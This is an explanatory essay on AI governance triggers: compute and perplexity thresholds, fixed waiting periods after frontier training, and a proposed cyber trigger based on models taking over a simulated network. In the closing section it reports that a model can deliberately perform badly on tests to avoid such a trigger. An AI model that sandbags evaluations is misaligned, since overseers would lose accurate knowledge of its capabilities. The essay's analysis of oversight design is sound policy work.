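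The Beijing wording also leaves a lot to interpretation. Anthropic's models do a growing share of the work of building their successors, but with human approval, so the company could say it is far from the line. A treaty would need a definition of approval that excludes a manager's sign-off on work that nobody understands.

### Why triggers based on computing power went stale

For several years lawmakers preferred to base the trigger on the number of calculations used to train a model, which seemed to leave no room for argument. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. California's law uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

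In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a forum discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

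*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks the company trains its models more efficiently.

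A trigger based on computing power goes stale at a predictable rate. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need

10^26 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

in 2026, which is below even the lower limit. At that rate, dividing the trigger by ten buys only about 2.1 years. The real rate may be different, but any fixed number of operations will correspond to more and more capable models. The trigger remains just as precise as it was in 2023, but it no longer picks out the models it was written to catch.

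EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks lowering the figure would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, but Anthropic's disclosure makes that doubtful for most Claude models. Limiting the rule to developers with large revenues, as California's law already does for its main duties, would meet much of the objection. Under that law, a state agency is also to recommend updated definitions every year, and the European Commission can amend its own figure.

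The disclosure causes more trouble for treaties. In backslashN's view, it is bad for agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for a different common measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki suggests that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they achieve a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

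Perplexity tracks a model's abilities more closely than computing power does, because it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. But it doesn't capture the later stage of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives the figures in the table. The capability scores come from an index Anthropic uses, where higher scores mean greater capability.

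| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity after first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or measure a model. Worse, they might respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

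Even an honest comparison between companies needs adjustment. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict. Staff at OpenAI replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He argues that if a limit covers only finished models, better methods will keep accumulating while the limit is in place.

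### When a fixed rule looks wrong

Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments, and his views show how the case for rigid rules can weaken with experience. In 2024 he wrote in the primer that a developer without adequate safeguards should not deploy or even store a model that had crossed the tripwire. By 2026 he doubted that anyone could specify the right conditions for a pause well enough to make it binding. The change was less complete than it seems, because the 2024 sketch already described tripwires as educated guesses that companies would refine.

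Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, that companies should sometimes follow even a rule they think foolish, because a company that obeys a rule only when it agrees with it would have done the same without the rule.

Which of them has the better case depends on how much harm a needless delay does. Suppose a company will want to override its rule ten times, and will be right seven times and wrong three times. If each wrong override causes expected harm of 20, the three together cause 60. If each needless delay causes harm of 1, perhaps because it lasts only a few weeks, the company should obey every time, because the seven needless delays cause harm of only 7. If each causes harm of 10, because the rule requires a pause of years, obeying every time causes harm of 70 and the company does better to use its judgement.

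A rule can therefore be worth keeping even if it is wrong in most of the cases where a company wants to break it, as long as obeying it is only a small burden. This fits Mowshowitz's view of modest burdens and Karnofsky's view of pauses that last for years. It also suggests that a fixed trigger should lead to a short, guaranteed delay more often than to an indefinite halt.

### Amodei's waiting period

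Amodei proposed almost exactly this kind of rule on November 30, 2026. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. For legislation, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

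The waiting period starts when training ends, whatever the model can do. Nobody has to decide that the model is dangerous, so nobody can delay that finding until launch day or argue that a test was unfair. Staff who have grown used to capable models must wait just as long as staff who find them alarming. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei ties Anthropic's six-week training delay to a "higher standard of alignment and security". Unlike the fixed waiting period, this will require the company to judge when it has met the standard.

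The waiting period also leaves some judgement about whether a model advances the frontier and what counts as capabilities research. A company that improved its model a little every week might say that no single version advanced the frontier, and the proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, work on safety and security may use the new model at once, and a project to make models follow instructions better could plausibly count as either that or capabilities research. Anthropic can also end the wait, since it calls it an experiment.

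Forecasters expect the effect to be modest.

| Estimate | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: delay until AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Lifland: delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Gould and Bostock: delay until superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

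These figures come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The figures are not independent, since both use models built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's article. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimate for the six-week training delay is even smaller, at two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

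Critics mostly object to the length of the wait. Häggström calculates that 14 days for each of six more generations of Claude would total 84 days, and considers this wholly inadequate for a technology that might kill everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) says that Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes this to the pressure of balancing safety with investors' demands. But a company can lengthen a working rule more easily than invent one in an emergency, and Lifland also sees value in practising.

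The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock later, at public release. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that a company not confident enough to release a model to the public should certainly not use it to build a successor. This version would have a practical advantage, because anyone can see when a company releases a model, whereas only insiders know when training ended. However, it would reward a company for releasing a dangerous model quickly. It would also have penalised Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview by preventing the company from using the model in its own research for as long as it kept it from the public.

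### A vague criterion rewritten

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for hacking if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A company could replace those words with a test on The Last Ones, the smallest of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks described earlier. That network is easier to attack than the targets OpenAI describes, which leaves a margin of safety.

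| What the old wording leaves open | Fixed trigger |
|---|---|
| Which target counts | A sealed copy of The Last Ones |
| How much success is enough | One complete takeover in 50 attempts |
| Under what conditions | No safeguards, no human help, and the best tools the developer has |
| Who decides | The AI Security Institute |
| What happens next | For 90 days, only defenders whose identity the company has checked may use the model |
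| When the rule can change | A looser version applies only to models whose training starts at least 90 days after publication |

The number of attempts matters because a capable model can fail by luck. If a model succeeds in a share p of attempts, the chance that it sets off the trigger in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True success rate | Chance of a trigger in 10 attempts | Chance of a trigger in 50 attempts |
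|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | nearly 100% |

Fifty attempts would catch almost every model that can take over the network one time in ten, but would also raise alarms for some models that almost never can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median takeover of the harder Zero Energy network cost $168, so 50 attempts at that rate would cost an affordable $8,400.

Claude Mythos Preview would have met this trigger in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 by May, since each took over the network in three of ten attempts. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, but OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale, so the rule would have changed what OpenAI did. Anyone writing the trigger now knows these results, but someone writing it in 2025 might have chosen a network that models took over much earlier or much later.

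The trigger would also have missed risks that OpenAI identified by judgement. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, two months before the institute reported any complete takeover of The Last Ones. A model could greatly speed up a skilled human hacker without finishing the network alone, or find serious flaws in phones and browsers, which the test does not include. A model could also avoid the trigger by deliberately doing badly, and OpenAI has found that Astra can do this on tests. The company should therefore not be free to release a model that meets the trigger, but should still be able to restrict other models on its own judgement.

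By December 2026, leading models could take over a much harder network in every completed run. Every new leading model would set off the trigger, and once freely downloadable models had the same ability, holding back another model for 90 days would protect very few people. The developer could allow for this by writing an expiry date into the rule from the start. It would then have to defend or replace the trigger on a date chosen before it knew which model would be waiting for release.
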